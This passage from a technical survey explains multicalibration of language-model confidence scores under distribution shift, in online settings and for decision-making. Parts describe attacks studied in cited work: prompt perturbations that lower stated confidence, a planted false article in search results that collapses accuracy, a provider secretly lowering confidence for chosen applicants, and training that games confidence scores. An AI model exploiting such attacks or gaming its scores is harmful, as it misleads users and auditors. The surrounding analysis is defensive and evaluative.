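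The equation also assumes that only the mix changes, while the probability that any given claim is correct stays the same. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) uses the standard name for this, covariate shift. An election can break the assumption by making yesterday's correct answer about who holds an office wrong today, and reweighting the old labels would not reveal the change.

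Label shift also breaks multicalibration. In label shift, the share of claims that are correct changes, but correct claims still look like earlier correct claims, and incorrect claims like earlier incorrect ones. Suppose someone makes a test harder by randomly discarding half of the questions the model answered correctly. Among claims with a score of 0.70, the ratio of right to wrong falls from 7:3 to 3.5:3, so accuracy drops from 70% to 54% in every group.

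### Surveys, political texts and benchmarks

Statisticians often want to use data from an old population to learn about a new one. They usually estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics comes from the old population. They use the scores to estimate w, then use w to reweight the old data. They have to repeat this work for each new population.

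In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed that one set of predictions can replace all these separate estimates. Suppose the predictions are fitted to have a small error α for every ratio w that a chosen family of propensity scores can produce. For any new population, the error of the average prediction is then at most the error of propensity weighting, plus α, plus a term for how badly the family describes the actual change. Kim and colleagues call their condition multicalibration but note that it is the weaker version, multiaccuracy.

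They tested this on 15-year death rates. In one US health survey, 27.7% of the 20,050 participants died, compared with 17.6% in a second survey with a different mix of people. They fitted a random forest, a standard prediction method, to the first survey, corrected it with groups found by regression, and averaged its predictions over the people in the second. The table gives errors in percentage points, with positive numbers for estimates that were too high.

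| People in the second survey | Actual death rate | Rate in first survey | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Corrected random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57% | +10.10 | +2.37 | +1.11 | +0.52 |
| White | 18.70% | +18.55 | +3.53 | +1.03 | +0.69 |
| Black | 18.94% | +4.14 | −4.00 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.23% | +1.57 | 0.00 | +6.03 | +1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.25% | +4.22 | +3.53 | +0.51 | +2.19 |

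The correction helped overall and in most groups, but it made the estimate for the oldest people worse, and its estimate for the youngest was still almost twice the actual death rate. Estimating separate propensity scores for each group reduced the errors for White and Black people to about the same level as the corrected forest's.

A second test shows how much the choice of groups matters. Kim and colleagues used survey data on who voted in the 2014 US midterm election and created increasingly extreme differences between the old and new populations. Corrections based on ridge regression kept the error low. Corrections based on decision trees worked when a decision tree described the change in population, but left considerable errors when a logistic formula described it.

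*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies multicalibration to estimating how common something is, such as a type of political text. A standard approach measures a classifier's error rates once and uses them to correct its estimates everywhere. Suppose a classifier never raises a false alarm and finds 90% of the relevant short texts but only 60% of the relevant long ones. On an even mix of the two, it finds 75%. In a country where all texts are long and half are relevant, it flags 30%, and dividing by 0.75 gives an estimate of 40% instead of 50%. Scores calibrated within each length would give the right answer.

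Linder and colleagues prove that multicalibration is enough for unbiased estimates under covariate shift. Multicalibration substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment across US states and when a language model classified political texts from four countries. They add that the calibration data should cover the main ways the populations may differ.

Fedorova and colleagues tested what happens without such coverage. They fitted corrections for Qwen3-8B's P(True) on one benchmark and applied them to another, for all 12 ordered pairs of their four benchmarks. The table gives Brier scores for five of the pairs.

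| Fitted on, tested on | No correction | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Both, fitted on the tested benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
| PopQA, MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.112 |
| MMLU, TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.163 |
| MMLU, PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.109 |
| TriviaQA, PopQA | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.109 |

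Applying a correction fitted on one benchmark to another can be worse than not correcting at all. This happened in three of the 12 combinations with topic groups and in one with both kinds of group. The model is much less accurate on PopQA than on MMLU, so a correction fitted on PopQA makes the scores for MMLU far too low.

Reasoning groups transferred much better than topic groups. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics found in one benchmark may describe another poorly, whereas a question such as "Does the reasoning express uncertainty?" means the same in any benchmark. A constant score equal to the model's accuracy on the new benchmark is harder to beat than uncorrected P(True). The transferred corrections that used both kinds of group beat this constant in seven of the 12 combinations, and those that used only topic groups beat it in one.

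Other corrections have the same difficulty. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method whose statistical guarantee doesn't cover changes in the questions. One variant had a low calibration error on familiar questions but did worse than raw token probabilities when the researchers moved it from one mathematics dataset to another.

### Questioners who choose the wording

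Someone who picks ordinary questions to embarrass a model also changes the mix of questions. If they choose by subject and the class includes that subject, the guarantee limits the calibration error as long as the group isn't too small. If they already know which questions the model gets wrong and ask only those, that group is outside the class, because no usable score can be calibrated on the model's own errors.

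Rewording a question can mislead people even when the scores are calibrated. Suppose half of all questions are easy and the model answers 95% of them correctly, while the other half are hard and it answers 50% correctly. Its claims get a score of 0.90 for 80% of the wordings of easy questions and 10% of the wordings of hard ones. The score is calibrated because 90% of all claims that receive it are correct: (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.90.

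Someone might reword a hard question until the score reaches 0.90. If each wording is an independent try, 88% of the hard questions will reach that score within 20 tries, but the answers will still be right only half of the time. The person may have no bad intentions and just want a confident answer. If the class included the group of hard questions, multicalibration would rule out a score of 0.90 for claims in that group that are right only half of the time.

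Xia and colleagues found that ordinary changes to the instructions hardly affect a model's stated confidence. Deliberate changes have a much larger effect. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for changes to prompts that would lower stated confidence without altering the meaning of the question. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo and checked the results on two larger models, though all four are now old. The questions covered general, medical and legal topics.

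The changes reduced average stated confidence by up to 30%. They also changed answers, and in some settings they changed every answer that was originally correct. Other attacks add text to the instructions that accompany every question, which can lower confidence for users who did nothing unusual. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried either didn't help or made things worse.

Lower confidence could make users lose trust in good answers. If a service sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, it could also swamp the reviewer with correct ones.

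Prompts changed in this way mostly lie outside the data distribution, because ordinary calibration data contain few of them. A program can recognise many of the changes, such as unusual spelling, so a developer could collect labelled examples of prompts with one of these changes and add those prompts to the class as a group. That would help only until the adversary switched to a different kind of change.

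Pressure from users can also distort a model's confidence. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) measures expected calibration error after each turn of a conversation and shows that user feedback, such as attempts at persuasion, can increase it. Calibration data made up of single questions don't include such conversations. The paper's remedy is to train the model to keep this error low at each turn, given the conversation so far.

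### False articles in search results

Many models search the web before answering, which lets an adversary influence the answer without changing the question. Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial collections of web pages for *Synthetic Web*, with 15,476 articles in total. The articles describe invented laws, companies and events, so a model can't answer from memory. They asked 587 questions ten times each, first with ordinary search results and then with one plausible false article at the top of the first results page. The model could still search without limit and read all the true articles.

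| Model | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models failed almost every question under both conditions. People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. That comparison covers only 50 questions from one of the collections, but it shows that the true articles contained enough information to answer them.

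The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. ECE and the Brier score got worse for all four models in the table. A confidence score equal to GPT-5's accuracy under ordinary search would be 47 points too high with the false article, unless the score fell too. The models rarely searched further when sources disagreed. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 search and reading requests per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article.

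If the group rules take only the question and the answer as input, they cannot define the group "answers based on a planted article". Rules that also take the sources as input could do better. In Shah and Ozgur's collections, several independent articles support each true answer, while the false claim usually appears in only one, so a program could recognise the group "answers that only one source supports".

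But including the group of single-source answers in the class isn't enough. If most of these answers in the calibration data are true, the correction will give them high scores. Planting a false article changes how often such answers are correct, so the covariate shift assumption no longer holds. The developer would need calibration data that includes planted articles in roughly the proportion users will encounter.

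### Providers who lower confidence for chosen people

The company that runs a model can be the adversary. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender alters its model to report low confidence for these people, then sends them through a long review that many will abandon. The predictions stay accurate, so an auditor who checks only accuracy will find nothing wrong.

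Rabanser and colleagues prove that a provider can alter a neural network's confidence in a chosen region of inputs without changing its output anywhere else. An auditor who tests only inputs outside that region therefore cannot detect the change.

An auditor can detect artificially lowered confidence by checking calibration within the affected group. Suppose a lender lowers its model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 for 5% of applicants, while the predictions for them are still right 90% of the time. Over all applicants, this adds only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 to the calibration error, which might be within the auditor's tolerance. But among 25 of the affected applicants, a calibrated confidence of 0.60 would mean about 15 correct predictions, and the auditor would see 22 or 23, which is about three standard errors too many.

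The lender could also cheat by showing the auditor an honest model and using another one on customers. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The check has three parts:

1. The auditor chooses a reference dataset with known outcomes and the largest acceptable calibration error.
2. The provider runs the deployed model on the dataset and proves that the scores really come from that model, without revealing its parameters.
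3. The provider proves that the calibration error computed from these scores is below the limit.

The proof in step 2 isn't enough without the calibration test, because a distorted model can run correctly and still produce distorted scores. Another solution is to prove that the provider trained the model honestly, but this is currently feasible only for simple models.

In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the calibration test detected artificially lowered confidence. They developed it for classifiers, not language models, and it works only if the reference data cover the affected region. If the data include no applicants from that region, the proof still certifies that the result was computed honestly, but the result is irrelevant to those applicants.

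Even if the data include such applicants, it still matters whether the class contains their group. A provider who knew the class could try to distort scores so that the errors cancel within every group the auditor checks, as they do in the example of mathematics and history in two languages. An auditor therefore has good reason to keep some groups secret.

### Training against the score

A developer might reward a model for answers with high confidence scores, since high scores are supposed to indicate correct answers. The model could then raise its reward without becoming more accurate.

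Suppose answers with decisive reasoning were right 90% of the time in the calibration data, because the model reasoned decisively only about easy questions. The correction gives these answers a score of 0.90. After training on that score, the model reasons decisively about everything, so every answer gets 0.90, but still only 62% are right. The class used for calibration includes the group of answers with decisive reasoning, but training has changed how often those answers are correct.

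The damage can be large even if that relation stays the same. Suppose a style of answer made up 1% of the calibration data, and training makes the model use it every time. The ratio w is then 100. A multicalibration error of 0.001 before training allows an error of up to 0.10 afterwards, and an error of 0.01 allows an error of up to 1, the maximum. The guarantee doesn't cover a style that never occurred in the calibration data.

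Fedorova and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the corrected scores out of training. A developer who has already trained on the scores would have to label new answers from the retrained model and fit the correction again.

Rewarding calibration itself is different, because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier penalty, favour honest confidence, so a model penalised by one can't earn more on average by sounding surer than it is. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can be combined with a reward for correct answers, provided that reward has enough weight.

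Some similar-looking rewards lack this property. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes subtracting the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a confidence of 0.70, but 0.30 for a confidence of 1. The penalty would therefore push the model towards certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong.

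*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two other recent rewards that aren't proper scoring rules. The first is based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. The second rewards a model for separating true answers from false ones, which doesn't require its confidence scores to be calibrated.

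### Correcting scores as labels arrive

The guarantees so far depend on new data resembling old data. Online multicalibration drops this assumption and corrects the scores continuously. In each round, a claim arrives, the algorithm gives it a score, and someone then reveals whether the claim is correct. An adversary may choose every claim and every outcome based on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

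The algorithm must use some randomness. If the adversary could predict each score exactly, it could make the claim wrong whenever the score was at least 0.5 and right whenever it was lower. Every score would then be off by at least 0.5, always in the same direction for a given score. The guarantee therefore assumes that the adversary fixes the outcome without seeing the current random choice.

*Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) treats the task as keeping many running totals small at once, one for each combination of group, score bin and direction of error. In outline, an algorithm of this kind works as follows:

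1. It gives each running total a weight, which grows quickly as the total grows.
2. When a claim arrives, it looks up the claim's groups and works out, for each possible score, whether the weights call for a higher or a lower one.
3. If they call for a higher score everywhere, it chooses 1, and if they call for a lower score everywhere, it chooses 0.
4. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring scores where the direction changes and picks one of them at random, with probabilities that balance the two.
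5. When the outcome arrives, it updates the totals.

The balancing in step 4 keeps the expected increase in the weighted errors small, whichever outcome occurs. With n score bins and T rounds, the expected error for every combination of group and bin is at most 4·√(ln(2|G|n)/T), plus a small rounding term. For 100 groups and 20 bins, this bound is about 0.115 after 10,000 claims and 0.012 after a million. The errors are measured as shares of all claims, so the bound again gives small groups little protection.

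*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) settles how fast the total error, added up over all score values, must grow in the worst case. Over T claims, it grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average error per claim shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average error is 0.10 after 1,000 claims and 0.01 after a million.

The rate comes from a trade-off between rounding error and chance variation. Suppose the algorithm knows the true probability of each claim and rounds it to one of m scores. Rounding shifts each probability by up to about 1/m, for a total of up to about T/m over T rounds. Each score is used about T/m times, so chance alone moves the number of correct claims at that score by about √(T/m), which adds up to about √(mT) over m scores. The two errors are equal when m = T^(1/3), where each is about T^(2/3).

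An algorithm can slightly reduce its ordinary calibration error by reporting scores that differ from the true probabilities. If too few claims scored 0.60 have been correct so far, it can give the next 0.60 to a claim with a probability of 0.62 and cancel part of the earlier error. The proof of the lower bound uses three groups to detect this: claims whose score is well above the true probability, claims whose score is well below it, and the rest. Misreporting the probabilities creates errors in the first two groups, while reporting them accurately leaves the random errors in the third.

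These groups depend on the score itself. If a fixed number of groups depend only on the claim, multicalibration is no harder than calibration as T grows, because a separate copy of the calibration algorithm can run on each combination of groups. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of groups, and the paper proves that the T^(2/3) rate returns once the number of groups grows as a power of log T.

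*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives a single algorithm whose total error over T claims grows at about √T on easy sequences and no faster than about T^(2/3) even in the worst case. After a million claims, the average error would be about 0.001 at the √T rate, compared with 0.01 at the T^(2/3) rate.

Online correction can handle new wordings, planted articles and retrained models because it learns from their labels, but it still protects only the groups in the class. If an adversary who knows the model's mistakes sends all the claims, every label is "incorrect" and the scores soon fall towards zero. If the adversary's claims are mixed with ordinary users' claims, and no rule in the class can tell them apart, the scores will be right only for the mixture as a whole.

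A short attack can also succeed before the scores adjust. Suppose an adversary gets 1,000 false claims scored at 0.90 in a sequence of a million claims. This adds 900 to the total error but only 0.0009 to the average, well below an allowed average error of 0.01.

### When labels are late or missing

The algorithm can learn from a claim only after the claim has been checked for correctness. A program can test code within seconds, but checking a medical answer may take weeks, and nobody checks most answers.

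Delayed labels weaken the guarantee. If each label arrives d claims late, a simple solution is to run d + 1 copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its previous label before it scores another claim. Each copy scores only T/(d + 1) of the T claims, and together their average error is about ((d + 1)/T)^(1/3). With a million claims and a delay of 999, the error is about 0.10, compared with 0.01 when there is no delay.

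*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a more general solution. It shows how to turn an ordinary online learning algorithm into one for multicalibration, using a second procedure that chooses the random scores. Online learning already has methods for delayed and partly hidden outcomes, so the conversion gives the first online multicalibration algorithms for both situations.

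When labels are missing, it matters which ones. If someone checks a random 1% of a million claims, the algorithm has 10,000 labels to learn from, and the rate above gives an error of about 0.05. But if reviewers check only answers with low scores, the algorithm gets no labels for false claims scored at 0.95. An adversary could keep producing such claims, and the algorithm would never correct their scores. Checking some high-scoring answers at random would provide the missing labels, although finding rare errors this way could take many labels.

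## What a user can do with a multicalibrated score

The main argument for multicalibration is practical: it lets people act on a score as if it were the true probability. Suppose an engineer can use a model's answer at once or spend time checking it first. Using a correct answer unchecked saves one hour. Using a wrong one costs nine hours of repairs. If the answer has a probability v of being correct, the expected saving is

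v·1 − (1 − v)·9 = 10v − 9.

The expected gain is positive only when v is above 0.9. More generally, if the user gains g from a correct answer and loses c from a wrong one, relying on the answer has a positive expected gain when the probability that it is correct exceeds c/(c + g).

Suppose the model gives 200 answers a score of 0.98 and 300 answers a score of 0.92. The engineer uses them all and expects to save 200 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.2 = 220 hours. If the scores are calibrated, 472 of the 500 answers are correct and 28 are wrong, so the actual saving is 472 − 28 × 9 = 220 hours. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this match between expected and actual savings "no surprises". It calls a second property "no regrets", meaning that no other way of using the score alone would do better.

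Both properties can fail for someone who asks about only one subject. Suppose 100 of the answers scored 0.92 are about medicine and only 80 of those are correct, while 196 of the other 200 are correct. A user with the same costs who asks only about medicine expects to save 20 hours on the medical answers but loses 100. Calibration within medicine would lower the score of these answers to 0.80, and the user would check them. The score of the other 200 would rise to 0.98. The total saving on all 500 answers would then be 320 hours instead of 220, so the correction also helps users who ask about all subjects.

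Higher stakes require more accurate scores. With these gains and losses, an error of 0.01 in the score changes the expected saving by 0.10 hours. If the multicalibration error is α and a group has a share P of all claims, the predicted and actual savings within the group differ by at most 10α/P per question. For α = 0.01 and a group with 10% of the claims, the limit is one hour, which is as much as a correct answer saves. If a wrong answer lost the user 99 hours, the limit would be ten hours. The same certified tolerance can therefore be strict enough for one user and far too loose for another.

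### One score for many decisions

The same mistake can have different consequences for different users, and the developer may not know any of them. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. The acceptable risk is higher for going for a walk than for working in a nursing home. The usual approach is to train a separate model for each loss function, a formula that rates how bad each combination of action and outcome is. The paper shows that one multicalibrated score can be used with many loss functions.

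The definition compares the score with a class C of rules. A rule c looks at a claim x and chooses an action, such as relying on short answers about chemistry and checking everything else. A score f is an omnipredictor with error δ if, for every loss function ℓ in some set, there is a function k such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ.

The function k maps the score to the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the score were the true probability, so a user can work it out from the loss function without any data. For the engineer, k is the rule "rely above 0.9". The right-hand side is a demanding benchmark because it uses the best rule in the class for each loss function separately.

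The theorem has three conditions:

- The score equals the accuracy at each value it takes, and its multicalibration error for the rules in C is at most α.
- The loss is convex in the action, so a compromise between two actions never costs more than the average of their costs.
- Changing the action by an amount s changes the loss by at most B·s.

The score is then an omnipredictor with δ = 2αB. Some common losses, such as the exponential loss, meet the third condition only over a limited range, which adds a small error.

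Choosing between relying on an answer and checking it fits these conditions if the action t is the probability of relying on it. The loss in hours is 9t if the answer is wrong and 1 − t if it is correct, since checking a correct answer wastes an hour. B is therefore 9. With α = 0.005, acting on the score loses at most 0.09 hours more per question than the best rule in the class.

The proof takes any rule c and looks at all the claims with one score v:

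1. Average the rule's actions over the correct claims, and separately over the incorrect ones. Replace each action with the average for its kind. By convexity, the loss doesn't rise. Nobody could follow this new rule without knowing which claims are correct, but its loss is a lower limit for the loss of the original.
2. Because the score is multicalibrated, the rule's actions have almost no correlation with correctness among these claims, so the two averages are nearly equal. Replace both with the rule's overall average. Across all score values, this adds at most 2αB to the loss.
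3. The rule now takes the same action for every claim with score v. A fraction v of these claims are correct, so k(v) is the best single action and does at least as well.

For example, suppose an engineer uses a rule to choose 50 of the 100 answers scored 0.80 to rely on without checking. If the rule adds no information to the score, about 40 of the 50 are correct, and the engineer loses 50 hours compared with checking all 100. If the rule picked 50 answers of which 49 were correct, it would save 40 hours, but then the score would not be multicalibrated for that rule.

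*Omnipredictors* also covers a user who asks about only one subject, if the class contains every comparison rule restricted to that subject. For actions between 0 and 1, the theorem then replaces α with 2α/P, where P is the subject's share of the claims. With α = 0.005 and a share of 10%, the engineer could lose up to 1.8 extra hours per question. This guarantee doesn't help the engineer, because checking every answer never takes more than one hour per question.

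The theorem's guarantee also depends on the comparison class. Suppose each claim has three yes-or-no features, all eight combinations are equally common, and a claim is correct exactly when it has an even number of the features. No single feature predicts correctness, so a score of 0.5 for every claim is perfectly multicalibrated for all weighted sums of the features. A user who relies on this score to guess whether each claim is correct will be wrong half the time, while the rule "guess correct if at least two features are present" is wrong only a quarter of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule applies a cut-off to a weighted sum, which puts it outside the class. The same example shows that the theorem can fail for non-convex losses, such as a penalty that jumps when the action crosses a threshold.

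### Weaker conditions that still support decisions

In the worst case, the number of labels multicalibration needs grows as the cube of 1/α. Reducing the engineer's extra time from 0.09 to 0.01 hours would take α ≈ 0.00056, which means several billion labels, ignoring constant factors. Researchers have therefore looked for less demanding ways to achieve omniprediction.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for an important set of convex losses, those that come from generalised linear models. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) notes that calibration and multiaccuracy can also cover non-convex losses, but the multiaccuracy condition then has to use test functions built from the losses as well as the rules.

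Even ordinary calibration is more than omniprediction needs. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) replace it with a condition on cut-offs:

max over θ of | E[ s(f(x))·(y − f(x)) ] |,

where s is +1 for scores below θ and −1 for scores above it. Suppose there are 20 equally common scores, alternately 5 points too high and 5 points too low. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. But on either side of any cut-off, the errors cancel except for at most one score, so the cut-off error is at most 0.005. The engineer's predicted saving is off by at most 0.025 hours per question.

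Okoroafor and colleagues prove that a score is an omnipredictor if it meets this condition and is multiaccurate for the right test functions. The test function for a rule c and a loss ℓ is the rule's loss when the claim is correct minus its loss when the claim is wrong. The engineer's test function is 1 − 10c(x), so it is enough for the average score to equal the accuracy both over all claims and over the claims the rule relies on.

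The proof uses the simulated labels from outcome indistinguishability, which mark each claim correct with a probability equal to its score. If both errors are at most ε and losses lie between −1 and 1, it runs as follows:

1. The cut-off condition ensures that a user who acts on the score has nearly the same average loss with real labels as with simulated ones. The difference is at most 2ε.
2. With simulated labels, the score is the true probability by construction, so acting on it is at least as good as following any rule.
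3. Multiaccuracy ensures that each rule has nearly the same average loss with simulated labels as with real ones. The difference is at most ε.

Acting on the score therefore costs at most 3ε more than the best rule. This argument never uses convexity.

Learning such a score takes about ε⁻² labelled claims, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the rules and losses. Ignoring constants and complexity factors, that is about 10,000 claims at ε = 0.01, compared with a million for multicalibration. The smaller number is close to what is needed to minimise a single loss. Noarov and Roth show that the better rate doesn't require randomised scores. But Okoroafor points out that these guarantees, which need fewer claims, do not directly yield multicalibration.

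The difference matters to someone who asks about only one subject. In the earlier example of calibrated multiaccuracy, chemistry answers scored 0.60 and 0.80 were both right 70% of the time. If a user gains one hour from a correct answer and loses three from a wrong one, the cut-off is 0.75. On average, each answer scored 0.80 saves this user 0.2 hours, as predicted, if they ask about history and chemistry equally often, but loses them 0.2 hours if they ask only about chemistry. A guarantee called panprediction addresses this by requiring omniprediction within each group. Noarov and Roth achieve it with fixed scores and the best possible dependence on ε.

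### Whether anyone could gain by reinterpreting the scores

The chemist in this example could do better by reading 0.80 as 0.70 and checking those answers. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* turns this idea into a measure of miscalibration. The calibration decision loss is the most that any user could gain by reinterpreting the scores:

max over ℓ and κ of E[ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(κ(f(x)), y)].

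Here κ is a reinterpretation that replaces each score with another, and ℓ is any suitably scaled proper loss, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest when the true probability is used. Anyone who chooses the best action for a given probability has a loss of this kind. If κ can be any function, the measure lies between ECE² and 2·ECE, so asking for a small ECE is nearly the same as asking for good decisions.

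An auditor can't estimate this version from a finite sample if the scores can take any value between 0 and 1. Allowing only smooth reinterpretations, which never move two scores further apart than they were, doesn't help. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that even then, no finite number of labels lets an auditor reliably distinguish perfectly calibrated scores from scores that some user could reinterpret for a gain of 1/8.

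The difficulty comes from users with a sharp cut-off. A smooth reinterpretation could map scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 to 0.5005, 0.4995 and 0.5005. A user with a cut-off of 0.5 would then rely on the first and third but not the second. However tightly the scores are packed, a smooth reinterpretation can select any subset of them. To rule out a selection that would benefit the user, the auditor would need to know the accuracy at every score, and the number of scores has no limit.

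The problem becomes manageable if reinterpretations must keep the scores in order, so that a higher score never gets a lower reading. About 1/ε² labels are then enough to estimate the possible gain to within ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Occasional reversals can also be allowed, but this takes more labels. A standard could also avoid the impossibility result by reporting scores on a fixed grid, such as multiples of 0.05, because the auditor would then have only 21 accuracies to estimate.

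The same work gives a stronger reason to use isotonic regression, the simple correction that Hansen and colleagues recommend trying first. The usual algorithm starts with the accuracy at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose accuracies are out of order. If scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 are equally common and have accuracies of 50%, 80% and 70%, the corrected scores are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. With enough data, this correction does at least as well on every proper loss as any other that keeps the order. But it uses only the score, so a user whose questions all come from one subject could still gain by reinterpreting the corrected score.

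### Decisions that depend on more than right or wrong

Some decisions depend on several possible outcomes, such as which disease a patient has and how severe it is. Calibrating all the probabilities together requires a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Utility calibration instead covers only a chosen list of decisions. For each decision, it compares the average benefit the model predicts with the benefit that follows, among cases with similar predictions.

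*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) shows that this check can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of having an infection and a 50% chance that the infection, if present, is severe, while the true figures are 50% and 40%. A treatment that helps only severe infections has a 20% chance of helping under both sets of figures, so the check finds no error for the treatment decision. But a doctor deciding whether to isolate the patient needs the chance of any infection, and the model's estimate of that is 10 percentage points too low.

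They arrange the outcomes in a tree, measure each branch's effect on the predicted benefit, and add the effects. In this example, the error about infection contributes +0.05 and the error about severity contributes −0.05. Their correction method, HUC-Boost, changes only the branches where it finds such an error. Branches that can't affect the listed decision drop out automatically. Anyone who cares only about the treatment can use the simpler check, which would also reveal the problem if the isolation decision were listed.

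The guarantee a user needs therefore depends on both the questions and the decision:

| User | Sufficient guarantee |
|---|---|
| Asks the usual mix of questions and relies on answers above a cut-off | Small cut-off error |
| Also wants to match the best rule in a known class | Small cut-off error and multiaccuracy for the matching test functions |
| Asks only about one listed subject | Panprediction, or multicalibration with that subject in the class |
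| Reads each score as a probability within any listed group | Multicalibration |
| Makes a few known decisions about several possible outcomes | Utility calibration for those decisions |

### Whether software and people use scores well

All these guarantees assume that the user acts sensibly on the score. Language models often don't act on their own stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned none, and a wrong answer lost up to 100. The prompt stated the penalty, but the models almost never abstained, even when it was extreme. Telling them to use their confidence to decide changed very little.

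The researchers then applied the cut-off themselves, using each model's stated confidence. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The points are averages over penalties of at least 10, scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Points when the model decides | Points with the cut-off applied |
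|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The cut-off improved all ten models' results, but each model still lost points overall, whereas abstaining from every question would have earned zero. Acting on calibrated scores can't lose points on average, so the remaining losses come from overconfidence. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result supports correcting the scores first and having a separate program apply the cut-off, instead of leaving the decision to the model.

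Stated confidence may also measure something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares how confidence varies with whether an answer is right and with whether the model commits to it. For Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the effect size was 0.002 for correctness and 0.351 for commitment. Models did abstain more often on questions they had answered wrongly, so their decisions contained some information about correctness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for confidence in different but equivalent ways can move the same answer across a cut-off. It recommends using confidence to decide when to seek outside verification.

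Calibration should reduce the overreliance reported in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). But people can also make poor use of perfectly calibrated scores, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) found in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, an experiment with 703 participants. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess.

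The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups, but the researchers varied which cards people saw. In one group, among piles with the same AI confidence, people tended to see more red cards when the pile contained fewer. Their own confidence was therefore misleading, and combining it sensibly with the AI's could still lead to a bad guess. People in the other two groups switched to the better colour after a wrong first guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

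Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then multicalibrated the AI's confidence in the misleading game, using participants' own confidence levels as the groups. This improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The researchers expect a larger effect with finer groups or more calibration data. The experiment used a simple card game with a deliberately built conflict, so the size of the effect may not carry over to questions for a language model. But the result shows that a useful group can depend on what the user believes, which a developer normally can't observe.

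Matching the AI's confidence to people's confidence could also help whoever designs the decision rule. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) uses data from two human studies to show that a learning algorithm built to assume this match can find a good rule more efficiently, even when the match is imperfect.

However, people's confidence may change once they see the scores. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which participants' confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's confidence, and this could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened the effect. A correction fitted to users' confidence before they saw the scores could therefore become outdated, and the developer would need new data from people who already use the system.

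## What passing the test does not show

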